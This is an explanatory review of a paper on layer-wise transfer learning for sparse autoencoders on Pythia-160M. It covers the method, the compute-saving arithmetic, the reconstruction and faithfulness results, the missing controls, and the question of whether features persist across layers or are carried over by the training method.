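# Layer-wise transfer learning for training sparse autoencoders

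## What the method does and why adjacent layers make it possible

Layer-wise transfer learning reduces the compute needed to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, starting from random weights. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues proposed doing this for only half of the layers. Each remaining layer starts with a copy of an adjacent layer's SAE, which is then adapted to the new layer with less training. They presented the method in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, and estimated that it saves 25 to 45 percent of the training compute.

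SAEs exist because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper with three of the same authors, justifies SAEs with two assumptions about why this happens. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations (the numbers that pass between layers), so a concept need not line up with any one neuron. The second is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting those directions overlap. An SAE is a tool for recovering the directions.

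### The residual stream and the SAE

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. A layer takes this vector as input, computes an update from it and adds the update back. The update comes from two blocks: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. If xᵢ is the vector that leaves layer i, and gᵢ stands for the layer's computation, then

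xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁).

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) unrolls this equation over all the layers, which shows that the final vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the sum of all the updates. The transfer method depends on each layer only adding to the stream, never replacing it.

An SAE has a single hidden layer. Given a vector x with n entries, its encoder computes

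f = σ(Ex + a)

and its decoder computes a reconstruction

x̂ = Df + b.

The vector f has m entries, one per feature. Row j of the matrix E is the direction used to detect feature j, and column j of D is the direction that feature j adds to the reconstruction. The vectors a and b are biases, and σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero. The ratio m/n is the expansion factor, so an SAE with expansion factor 8 has eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions.

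Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, here the L1 norm (the sum of the feature activations), and λ sets its weight. In this classic version σ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues note in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) that, for a given training method and dictionary size, more sparsity normally reduces reconstruction accuracy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty and found a smooth trade-off. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations. If so, the decomposition an SAE learns may depend partly on where training starts, and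 a transferred SAE starts from the weights of one trained on an adjacent layer.

### The cost of one SAE per layer

Cunningham and colleagues ran the model over the Pile, a large public collection of text, saved the activation vectors at one layer, and trained their SAEs on them. They needed 5 to 50 million vectors, and a run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Training sets soon grew, and a year later Ghilardi and colleagues used 1 billion tokens for each SAE they trained from scratch.

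SAEs also grow with the model. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has a residual stream of dimension 4,096. An expansion factor of 32 gives 131,072 features, so the encoder and decoder matrices of a single layer's SAE have 2 × 4,096 × 131,072, or about 1.07 billion, parameters. Training one for each of the model's 32 layers brings the total to about 34 billion parameters, roughly four times the size of the model. Researchers often want separate SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs as well, which would triple that total. Ghilardi and colleagues note in *Group-SAE* that working out what the features mean can then cost thousands of dollars, even with automated labeling.

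### Why a neighbor's SAE is a plausible starting point

An SAE on layer i may well have a better starting point than random weights, because most of what is in xᵢ was already in xᵢ₋₁.

How much carries over is an empirical matter. Gromov and colleagues measured it while looking for layers that they could delete from a model without much harm. Their yardstick is the angular distance between the residual stream at two depths:

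d(x, y) = (1/π) · arccos( x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖) ).

Two vectors that point the same way have distance 0, two at right angles have 0.5, and two opposite ones have 1. The team averaged this distance over 10,000 text samples for each of seven models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Deeper layers were very similar to their neighbors, and shallow layers less so. The final layer was an exception, because stretches of the network that included it had the largest distances, or close to it, in most models.

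Gromov and colleagues could remove up to about half of the layers of Llama-2-70B, followed by a little repair training, before its accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed. But next-token prediction got steadily worse with every layer removed, and mathematical reasoning got worse immediately. So the updates from those deep layers were small, but the model still used them.

None of the seven models belongs to the Pythia family, on which Ghilardi and colleagues tested transfer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity of adjacent layers in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 10 million tokens and first subtracted each layer's mean vector. Similarity rose with model size. Pythia-160M, the model used in the transfer experiments, is the second smallest of the six, so it is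 probably not the easiest case for the method. Ghilardi and colleagues expect transfer to be more beneficial in larger models, though they did not test any.

Ghilardi and colleagues argue in *Group-SAE* that an SAE can be reused across layers whose vectors are similar. For a feature direction w of length one, the overlap w·x equals ‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and x. If two layers' vectors point in nearly the same direction, they make nearly the same angle with every feature, so they tend to activate the same ones. When a token's vector moves from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ, its overlap with any direction of length one changes by at most ‖gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)‖, the length of the update. Where updates are short compared with the residual stream vector, an encoder from the layer below is already close to usable.

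An SAE copied from layer i−1 will not fit layer i exactly, for two reasons. The first is scale. Lawson and colleagues found that the average length of the residual vector grows from layer to layer, so biases that suited layer i−1 will be somewhat off at layer i even if every direction is still correct. Fine-tuning should correct this easily. The second reason is more serious. Layer i adds the update gᵢ, and the SAE from layer i−1 was not trained on it. The copied dictionary can describe the part of the vector carried over from layer i−1 very well and still have no features for what layer i adds. It is harder to tell whether a short fine-tuning run learns those features than whether it lowers the reconstruction error.

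### Forward and backward transfer

Ghilardi and colleagues hypothesized that the weights of an adjacent layer's SAE would remain useful for reconstruction and that, after fine-tuning on the new layer, the SAE would capture features as interpretable as those of an SAE trained there from scratch.

Forward transfer starts layer i's SAE from the trained SAE of layer i−1, and backward transfer starts it from the trained SAE of layer i+1. It isn't obvious which should work better. A dictionary from layer i−1 lacks features for whatever layer i adds, while one from layer i+1 has features for an update that hasn't happened yet at layer i and may lack some that are no longer used at layer i+1.

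The recipe is short:

1. Train SAEs from scratch on every other layer.
2. For each layer in between, copy all the weights of the neighboring SAE, from below for forward transfer or from above for backward transfer.
3. Continue training the copy on the activations of its new layer.
4. Stop when the loss reaches a chosen value or the compute budget runs out.

In a 12-layer model with layers numbered 0 to 11, forward transfer means training SAEs from scratch on the even layers and fine-tuning copies of them for the odd layers. Backward transfer trains the odd layers' SAEs from scratch and fine-tunes copies for the even layers. (The paper's general formula lets the forward series run up to layer L, which is one past the top when counting starts at 0.) Both directions use the same six pairs of layers, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, and differ only in which layer of each pair has its SAE trained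 from scratch. Both include the pair 10 and 11, where the evidence from Gromov and colleagues gives the most reason for doubt. *Group-SAE* holds that the last layer needs its own SAE.

Layers alternate between training an SAE from scratch and fine-tuning a copy from a neighboring layer. Every copy therefore comes from an SAE trained from scratch, which protects quality because errors can't build up from one copy to the next. Alternating also limits the compute saved, since half of the layers still need full training however little compute the fine-tuning takes.

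A copied SAE starts with the same features in the same positions as the SAE at the neighboring layer. Fine-tuning then shifts each feature's directions without changing the numbering, so feature 500 at layer i develops from feature 500 at the neighbor. SAEs trained from scratch lack this correspondence because their numbering depends on the random starting weights. Lawson and colleagues point out that matching features across layers is not straightforward, and that this can complicate circuit analysis, the attempt to trace how a model computes something step by step. An inherited feature may provide a useful link between layers, or it may keep the new SAE from learning something specific to its own layer.

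### The experimental set-up

Pythia-160M has 12 layers and a residual stream of dimension 768. It is much smaller than the models most people use, which makes it practical to train an SAE from scratch on every layer. Ghilardi and colleagues did this, using 1 billion tokens of the Pile for each SAE. They then ran forward transfer into layers 1 to 11 and backward transfer into layers 0 to 10. The experiments therefore cover every adjacent pair in both directions, not only the six pairs the recipe would use, and each transferred SAE can be compared with one trained from scratch on the same layer.

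| Setting | From scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 billion | up to 500 million |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| Saved checkpoints | – | every 100 million tokens |
| Starting weights | random | SAE of an adjacent layer |

All the SAEs are trained on the residual stream after a layer's MLP has added its output. They have an expansion factor of 8, which gives 6,144 features, and were trained with a batch size of 4,096 and a sparsity weight λ of 1.0. Fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate, so it takes smaller steps away from the copied weights. The five checkpoints, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the from-scratch training budget, show how quickly a copied SAE adapts to its new layer. The authors kept one fixed set of hyperparameters throughout, and they list λ and the expansion factor among those to vary in later work.

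The set-up is partly unclear because Ghilardi and colleagues define an SAE in its classic form, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, but state that they trained with JumpReLU, which is a different design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced JumpReLU SAEs, explain that an L1 penalty depends on how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. Training therefore shrinks the activations, which makes the reconstruction worse. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. It is paired with an L0 penalty, which counts the active features regardless of how strongly they fire. A slight shift in a threshold usually leaves the loss on a given input unchanged, so ordinary gradients can't be used to set the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from inputs that land close to the threshold.

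This means that a transferred JumpReLU copy also inherits 6,144 thresholds tuned to the magnitudes of another layer. The published settings include an "L1 warm-up" over the first 5 percent of training, which suggests an L1 penalty but could also be a leftover name in the training software.

Ghilardi and colleagues promised to release both their code and their SAEs. The SAEs are public on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in MechInterpol's repository *pythia-160m-deduped-rs-post*. It has a folder for each of the 12 layers plus one for forward and one for backward transfer, and the account that uploaded them, ghidav, is the first author's. The name refers to the version of Pythia-160M trained on a deduplicated Pile. The contents fit the paper's description. The weights file for the from-scratch layer 6 SAE, in a subfolder labeled 1B, is 37.8 megabytes, which is what 6,144 features on 768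 dimensions should take up at four bytes per number. *Group-SAE* came with a public code repository, but none has turned up for the transfer paper. Anyone can therefore download the SAEs and repeat the measurements on them, but repeating the fine-tuning means rebuilding it from the list of settings, and it is still unclear which activation function to use.

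## How much training is saved and how well the activations are reconstructed

The usual way to judge an SAE's reconstructions is to run the language model on them. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's output, let the later layers run as normal, and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. They use the cross-entropy loss (CE), the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Ghilardi and colleagues convert this loss into a cross-entropy loss score:

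score = (CE_zero − CE_SAE) / (CE_zero − CE_model).

CE_model is the loss of the unmodified model, CE_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and CE_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, uses the same formula and calls the result "loss recovered".

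Small differences in the score matter, because zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a score close to 1 can mean noticeably worse predictions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured a loss of 3.95 for Pythia-160M, and an SAE at its middle layer added 0.16. If zeroing the layer raised the loss to 12 (an invented figure), the SAE would score 0.98, even though the model would give the correct token about 15 percent less probability than it does without the SAE.

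### Applying an SAE to the wrong layer

Before any fine-tuning, Ghilardi and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer by applying each of their 12 from-scratch SAEs to the activations of every layer. Transfer worked partially between adjacent layers, and better on the layer before an SAE's own than on the layer after. For example, layer 6's SAE should reconstruct layer 5's activations better than layer 7's. The researchers concluded that zero-shot transfer might not be reliable enough for practical use and recommended fine-tuning.

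They explain the result by the small angular distances that Gromov and colleagues found between adjacent layers. Those distances may explain why an SAE from a neighboring layer works at all, but not why one direction works better, because the distance from layer 5 to layer 6 is the same as from 6 to 5. A likelier reason is that an SAE from the layer below lacks features for the newest update, while one from the layer above mostly has extra features, and missing features probably do more harm than unused ones.

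### The normalized score

To measure what fine-tuning contributes, Ghilardi and colleagues define a normalized score:

normalized score = (fine-tuned − zero-shot) / (from scratch − zero-shot).

All three terms are cross-entropy loss scores on the same layer. The result is 0 if fine-tuning did not improve the copy's score, 1 if the fine-tuned copy matches the SAE trained from scratch, and more than 1 if the fine-tuned copy is better.

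An SAE with better reconstruction can have a lower normalized score, as two invented examples show. Suppose the from-scratch SAE scores 0.95 in both. If a copied SAE scores 0.80 on its new layer before fine-tuning and 0.94 afterwards, fine-tuning has closed 0.14 of a 0.15 gap, so the normalized score is 0.93. If the copy instead starts at 0.94 and ends at 0.945, fine-tuning has closed 0.005 of a 0.01 gap, so the normalized score is only 0.5.

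The second case is transfer between layers 5 and 6 of Pythia-160M, which has the lowest normalized scores in the experiment. Between 100 million and 500 million tokens of fine-tuning, the score rises from 0.439 to 0.488 for forward transfer into layer 6 and from 0.375 to 0.425 for backward transfer into layer 5. These low scores don't indicate poor reconstructions. Ghilardi and colleagues explain that the copied SAEs were already nearly as good as the from-scratch SAEs before fine-tuning, which left little gap to close. The alternating recipe would not use either transfer, because it pairs layer 4 with 5 and layer 6 with 7.

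High normalized scores also call for some caution, because part of the zero-shot gap probably comes from the difference in scale between layers. Closing that part of the gap counts fully toward fine-tuning's score, although simply rescaling the copied SAE might close much of it. Ghilardi and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a rescaled copy.

### Whether transfer improves the reconstruction

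The paper's abstract states that transfer "not only maintains but often improves" the quality of the learned representations. The normalized scores in its appendix support the first half of that claim better than the second:

| New layer | Forward, 100M tokens | Forward, 500M tokens | Backward, 100M tokens | Backward, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.951 |
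| 2 | 0.960 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.005 | 1.052 | 1.098 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| 7 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 1.044 | 1.056 |
| 8 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| 9 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.939 | 0.976 |
| 11 | 1.003 | 1.006 | – | – |

At 500 million tokens, 17 of the 22 transfers had closed at least 90 percent of the gap, but only four scored above 1, meaning they beat training from scratch on this measure. Forward transfer into layers 3 and 11 beat it by about half a percent of the gap, and backward transfer into layers 3 and 7 beat it by 10 and 6 percent.

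Longer training may explain some of the cases where the copies did better. A copy fine-tuned on 500 million tokens has been trained on 1.5 billion in total, including 1 billion on the neighboring layer, while the SAE it is compared with has been trained on 1 billion. This is a weaker explanation for backward transfer into layers 3 and 7, where the copies were already ahead after 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. More fine-tuning also did not always help. The score for backward transfer into layer 9 fell from just above 1 to just below it, and the score for layer 8 fell slightly.

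The alternating recipe needs only half of these transfers. Forward transfer into the odd layers averages a normalized score of 0.94 at 100 million tokens and 0.96 at 500 million. Backward transfer into the even layers averages 0.90 and 0.92. Most of the benefit comes in the first 100 million tokens per layer, and the next 400 million close only another 2 or 3 percent of the gap.

### Which direction works better

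Those averages favor forward transfer, but Ghilardi and colleagues report that backward transfer was consistently better on the average reconstruction metrics. Both can be true because the two directions have different baselines. Zero-shot transfer works better backward, which leaves a smaller gap to close. For example, if the from-scratch SAE scores 0.95, a backward copy that improves from 0.90 to 0.942 has a normalized score of 0.84. A forward copy that improves from 0.80 to 0.94 has a higher normalized score, 0.93, even though its final reconstruction is slightly worse. Normalized scores therefore don't show which direction gives the better SAE.

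The unnormalized averages are hard to compare because they cover different layers. The forward average leaves out layer 0, the backward average leaves out layer 11, and the from-scratch average includes all 12. This matters most for the L2 loss, the squared reconstruction error. Activation vectors get longer with depth, so the error is probably largest in the last layers. Backward transfer could then look better on this metric, even against the from-scratch SAEs, without being better on any layer. Averaging all three over layers 1 to 10 would remove this problem, and anyone could do it with the released SAEs.

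Squared error is also hard to interpret for Pythia-160M. At the model's middle layer, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for about 93 percent of the variance in the activations. Their SAEs left 1 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 15 percent of the variance outside that direction. Missing 1 percent of the variance along the dominant direction would add nearly as much squared error as everything their SAEs missed in the other directions. A difference in L2 loss between two SAEs may therefore depend largely on how well each reconstructs the dominant direction. The cross-entropy score avoids this problem because it measures how reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions.

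### How many tokens the recipe saves

The estimated saving depends on two quantities:

saving = (share of layers transferred) × (1 − share of tokens used).

Training all 12 SAEs from scratch takes 12 billion tokens. With the alternating recipe, six from-scratch SAEs take 6 billion. Fine-tuning the other six on 100 million tokens each adds 0.6 billion, for a total of 6.6 billion and a saving of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. With 500 million tokens each, the total is 9 billion and the saving is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. (The appendix prints this last step as 9 billion divided by 12 billion, which is 75 percent. The numerator should be the 3 billion tokens saved.)

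In the main text, Ghilardi and colleagues instead report that forward transfer cut the total training steps by 42 percent and backward transfer by 46 percent. They refer to the appendix for details, but the appendix doesn't show how they got either figure and gives the same range for both directions. Under the formula above, a saving of 42 percent would correspond to about 160 million tokens of fine-tuning per transferred layer, and 46 percent to about 80 million, which is less than the first checkpoint they evaluated. The 25 to 45 percent range is more reliable because it follows from the stated set-up.

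The 45 percent figure is also based on a checkpoint taken partway through a 500-million-token run. A run planned to stop at 100 million tokens could use a different learning-rate schedule and might do somewhat better or worse. Tokens are also only a rough measure of compute. The count leaves out the compute used to run the language model to produce the activations. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi and colleagues) includes this compute, and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports its saving in arithmetic operations.

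Alternation can save at most 50 percent, but a chain of copies could save more. Training one SAE from scratch and passing it through the other 11 layers in turn, with 100 million tokens at each step, would take 2.1 billion tokens and save about 82 percent. Ghilardi and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show how quickly errors would build up along the chain.

The paper's tables contain the results for a plan it doesn't propose, which saves more training than alternation and still copies only from SAEs trained from scratch. Layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 get from-scratch SAEs, and each is copied to the layers directly below and above, where the copy is fine-tuned on 100 million tokens. The total is 4.8 billion tokens, a saving of 60 percent. The eight transfers have an average normalized score of 0.95, slightly higher than either version of the alternating recipe at the same checkpoint.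 That average mixes forward and backward baselines, so it doesn't prove that the reconstructions are better, but it suggests that the 50 percent limit on savings comes from using only one direction at a time.

### Controls that the comparison lacks

All of these savings are relative to training an SAE from scratch on 1 billion tokens for every layer. Another way to reduce training is to train every SAE from scratch but stop sooner. With the 6.6 billion tokens that the recipe uses, one could train 12 SAEs from scratch on 550 million tokens each. If 100 million tokens per SAE were enough, training from scratch would take only 1.2 billion tokens in total, fewer than transfer uses.

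Ghilardi and colleagues don't report how transferred SAEs compare with SAEs trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. Their "No Transfer" baseline is the finished SAE, trained on 1 billion tokens, and none of their tables or figure captions describes a from-scratch SAE at 100 to 500 million tokens. Their from-scratch runs passed through those token counts, so the comparison would have required little more than evaluating saved checkpoints. Without it, we can't tell how much of the training saved is due to starting from a neighbor's weights and how much is due to the diminishing returns of training any SAE for longer.

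Other work suggests that those diminishing returns are strong, so stopping early loses some quality, but perhaps not much. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs at several points in a 500-million-token run and found that many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. The metrics continued to improve slowly after that, and they warn that a small numerical gain may be a large qualitative one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also found that reconstruction metrics kept rising throughout training for all four SAEs in a comparison of architectures.

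*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for Pythia-160M. It reports SAEs trained from scratch on layer 6 with 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. For ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 features and the strongest sparsity penalty tested, the cross-entropy loss score was 0.908 with 5 million tokens and 0.910 with 500 million. With a penalty half as strong, the scores were 0.949 and 0.953. These differences are tiny given the hundredfold increase in data, although the SAEs trained on less data had about 10 percent more features active per token, which probably raised their scores.

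Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed and varied only how much fresh data the SAE received. If so, their small-data SAEs did not take proportionally less compute to train. They also state that they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048, which would allow only about 2,400 steps with 5 million tokens. These statements seem to conflict, so their result is better evidence about how much data an SAE needs than about how long it needs to train.

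Sparsity is another uncontrolled variable. Sparser SAEs usually reconstruct worse, so a fair comparison needs SAEs with a similar L0, the average number of features active per token. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing a new method at several sparsity levels against matched baselines. Ghilardi and colleagues plotted L0 but did not compare SAEs at equal L0. In the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M with 500 million tokens, raising L0 from 163 to 241 improved the score from 0.910 to 0.935. A modest difference in L0 could therefore determine whether a transferred SAE scores better or worse than one trained from scratch in the appendix tables.

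Ghilardi and colleagues also don't describe any repeated runs with different random seeds. When the zero-shot gap is small, the normalized score magnifies chance variation. With a gap of 0.01, as in the second invented example, a change of 0.001 in the fine-tuned score moves the normalized score by 0.1. The two wins for forward transfer, at 1.005 and 1.006, are too narrow to count as improvements without repeated runs.

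Transfer could still speed up training. *SAEBench* used a learning rate of 0.0003, ten times the rate that Ghilardi and colleagues used to train from scratch, and batches half the size, so its SAEs took more and larger steps for the same number of tokens. The from-scratch SAEs on Pythia-160M may have been far from fully trained at 100 million tokens, in which case a copied SAE would have benefited from starting partly trained. A higher learning rate might have removed much of that advantage without extra compute.

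## What happens to the learned features

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same layer equally well and still learn different features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Reconstruction was nearly the same, but only 47 percent of the features in their ReLU SAE closely matched a feature in the reference. For BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active features, the figure was 29 percent. Good reconstruction scores therefore don't establish whether a transferred SAE's features matter to the model's computation, whether people can interpret them, or whether they describe the new layer or still describe the old one.

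### Whether the features are useful to the model

Faithfulness and completeness measure how much of a model's performance on a task depends on a small set of features. Ghilardi and colleagues used three standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". In the greater-than task, it completes a span of years and should choose an end year later than the start. In subject-verb agreement, it should choose the verb form that fits the subject. The model's performance on each example, m, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.

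The first step is to rank the features by their effect on m. One could change a single feature from its normal activation f_c to f_w, its activation in a contrasting run that favors the wrong answer, and see how far m moves. That takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (∂m/∂f) × (f_w − f_c).

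The estimate is a linear approximation using the derivative at f_c, so it can be inaccurate for features with strongly nonlinear effects.

The next step is to keep the N highest-ranked features, call them C, and set all the others to their average activations:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the score of the unmodified model and m(∅) is the score with every feature set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula but sets the features in C to their averages and keeps the rest. High faithfulness means the chosen features are enough for the task, and low completeness means the model does poorly without them. Suppose m is 4 for the unmodified model, 0 with every feature averaged, 3 with only the chosen features and 1 without them. Faithfulness is then 0.75 and completeness is 0.25.

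Ghilardi and colleagues measured faithfulness by keeping 123 to 492 features, or 2 to 8 percent of the dictionary, and completeness by removing 4 to 100. On average, the SAEs trained with forward or backward transfer scored better than those trained from scratch at every checkpoint, with little difference between the two directions.

This is good evidence that transferred features are useful, but weaker evidence that they are better. The averages cover different layers, as the reconstruction averages do. The comparison also used a fixed N without matching L0, which favors sparser SAEs because 123 features are a larger share of their active features. Features were ranked separately for each example, so high faithfulness shows that a few features suffice for each sentence, but they may not be the same few throughout the task.

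A second measure gave a conflicting result. Direct logit attribution estimates how much each active feature pushes the model toward the right answer. For feature j it is

f_j (d_j · g),

where d_j is the feature's decoder direction and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the layer's activations. Ghilardi and colleagues averaged this over features on 64 handcrafted prompts. Forward transfer scored consistently above the from-scratch baseline and backward transfer consistently below it, although backward transfer had the better average reconstruction.

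That average may not be very informative about the features. The sum of f_j d_j over the whole dictionary is Df, which equals x̂ − b. If the average covers all 6,144 features and keeps their signs, as the published formula suggests, it equals (x̂ − b) · g divided by 6,144. It then depends on the reconstruction and the decoder bias, but not on how the SAE divides the reconstruction among its features. The difference in layer coverage could also produce the pattern if attribution grows with depth. Comparing the same layers would show whether the conflict is real.

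### Whether people can interpret the features

To test interpretability, Ghilardi and colleagues ran the SAEs on about 1 million tokens and drew 32 random features from each. Human labelers saw the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and the output tokens it promoted or suppressed most, then judged whether the feature was interpretable. The share of interpretable features did not differ significantly between forward transfer, backward transfer and training from scratch.

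With 32 features, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. If labelers accepted 24 of the 32 features from one SAE, they would have had to accept only about 16 from another for a standard test at the 5 percent level to detect a difference. Pooling 11 layers gives 352 features per direction, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 percentage points. The results therefore make a collapse in interpretability unlikely, but the comparison could easily have missed a modest loss. Ghilardi and colleagues don't state how many people labeled the features or whether the labelers knew which SAE a feature came from.

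An interpretable feature doesn't necessarily belong to the new layer, since a feature copied unchanged from a neighboring layer would be just as easy to label. It may not even reflect something the model learned. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random, untrained weights. Those SAEs could still score highly on automated interpretability tests, although few of their features reappeared when the SAEs were trained from a different random seed.

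### How close the features are to those of a from-scratch SAE

Ghilardi and colleagues compared each transferred SAE with the from-scratch SAE on the same layer using mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). MMCS is the average cosine similarity between each feature in one SAE and its closest match in the other. If an SAE has three features with best matches of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, its MMCS is 0.75. Three matches of 0.75 would give the same score, so MMCS can't distinguish a few missing features from a small shift in all of them. The score also depends on which SAE's features are averaged. Averaging over the transferred SAE's features could miss a feature that exists only in the from-scratch SAE.

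MMCS declined in deeper layers and dropped sharply at the end of the network. According to the paper's notation, the sharp drop occurred in backward transfer from the last layer to the layer before it, layer 10. At that layer, the transferred SAE closed 98 percent of the reconstruction gap, so it reconstructed nearly as well as the SAE trained from scratch, but its features were noticeably different. Ghilardi and colleagues recommend caution about transfer at the last layer.

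These comparisons lack a baseline, because two SAEs trained from scratch on the same layer also differ when they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of features were shared across random seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward network in Llama-3-8B. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

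Two later papers provide baselines for Pythia-160M itself. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on layer 9 with an expansion factor of 8, as Ghilardi and colleagues did. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained larger SAEs on layer 6. In the table below, a feature is stable if it has a match of at least 0.7 in every other run. For Gerasimov and colleagues, it needs such a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs.

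| Source | Model and layer | SAE type and size | Average similarity between seeds | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 9 | ReLU, 6,144 | 0.83–0.89 | – |
| Choi and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 9 | TopK, 6,144 | 0.67–0.81 | – |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 6 | TopK, 12,288 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 7 | ReLU, 16,384 | – | 76–81% |
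| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 7 | JumpReLU, 16,384 | – | 60–62% |

An MMCS of 0.8 to 0.9 could therefore mean that a transferred SAE is about as close to the from-scratch SAE as a second from-scratch run would be. The right baseline depends on the activation function, and it is unclear which one the transferred SAEs use. Choi and colleagues matched features one to one, while MMCS lets several features share a match, so MMCS on their SAEs would be at least as high as their one-to-one score. The other two papers also used the same data order for every seed, which Lim and colleagues think makes the features easier to match.

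The baseline may also change with depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 generally became more reproducible in deeper layers, but some Pythia settings didn't follow that trend. If Pythia-160M follows it, differences between seeds can't explain why MMCS declines. It's hard to know whether it does without a second seed for each layer.

### Feature transfer

Ghilardi and colleagues inspected the features by hand and noticed that many were the same as in the starting SAE. They call this feature transfer and report that it particularly affects the most interpretable features. Transferred features are easy to spot because they keep their indices when the SAE is copied. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also follows features by index, across SAEs for successive checkpoints of a model.

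The feature transfer score compares each feature with the one at the same index in the starting SAE. It is the percentage of tokens the two features share across three lists: the output tokens each promotes most, the output tokens each suppresses most, and the tokens that activate each most strongly. Backward transfer had lower overlap than forward transfer for every starting SAE except layer 1's. This makes sense if a backward copy has to replace features for an update that hasn't happened yet at its new layer.

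Two of the three lists depend only on the decoder direction, so a feature whose decoder direction barely changed can score well even if it now activates on different tokens. The score also has no from-scratch baseline. Ghilardi and colleagues considered that comparison too demanding because of the number of feature pairs, but two SAEs of this size have only about 38 million, and computing MMCS already compares them all. One could match each feature to its closest counterpart and measure their token overlap.

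The paper illustrates feature transfer with feature 949, which activates on similar text in the SAEs for layers 7, 8 and 9. The layer 7 and layer 9 SAEs both started as copies of the layer 8 SAE, so the example shows that the feature persisted through both fine-tuning runs, not that three SAEs learned it independently.

### Persistence or inertia

Feature transfer has two possible explanations. Under persistence, the model carries the same information through several layers, so the same feature is correct for each of them. Under inertia, fine-tuning leaves the feature near its starting point, even though an SAE trained from scratch would have used that part of its dictionary for something else. Ghilardi and colleagues acknowledge that feature transfer may prevent a fine-tuned SAE from discovering features specific to its layer. Inertia would also mislead anyone tracing a circuit, because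 a shared index would suggest that the model carries a feature across layers when the match came from the training method.

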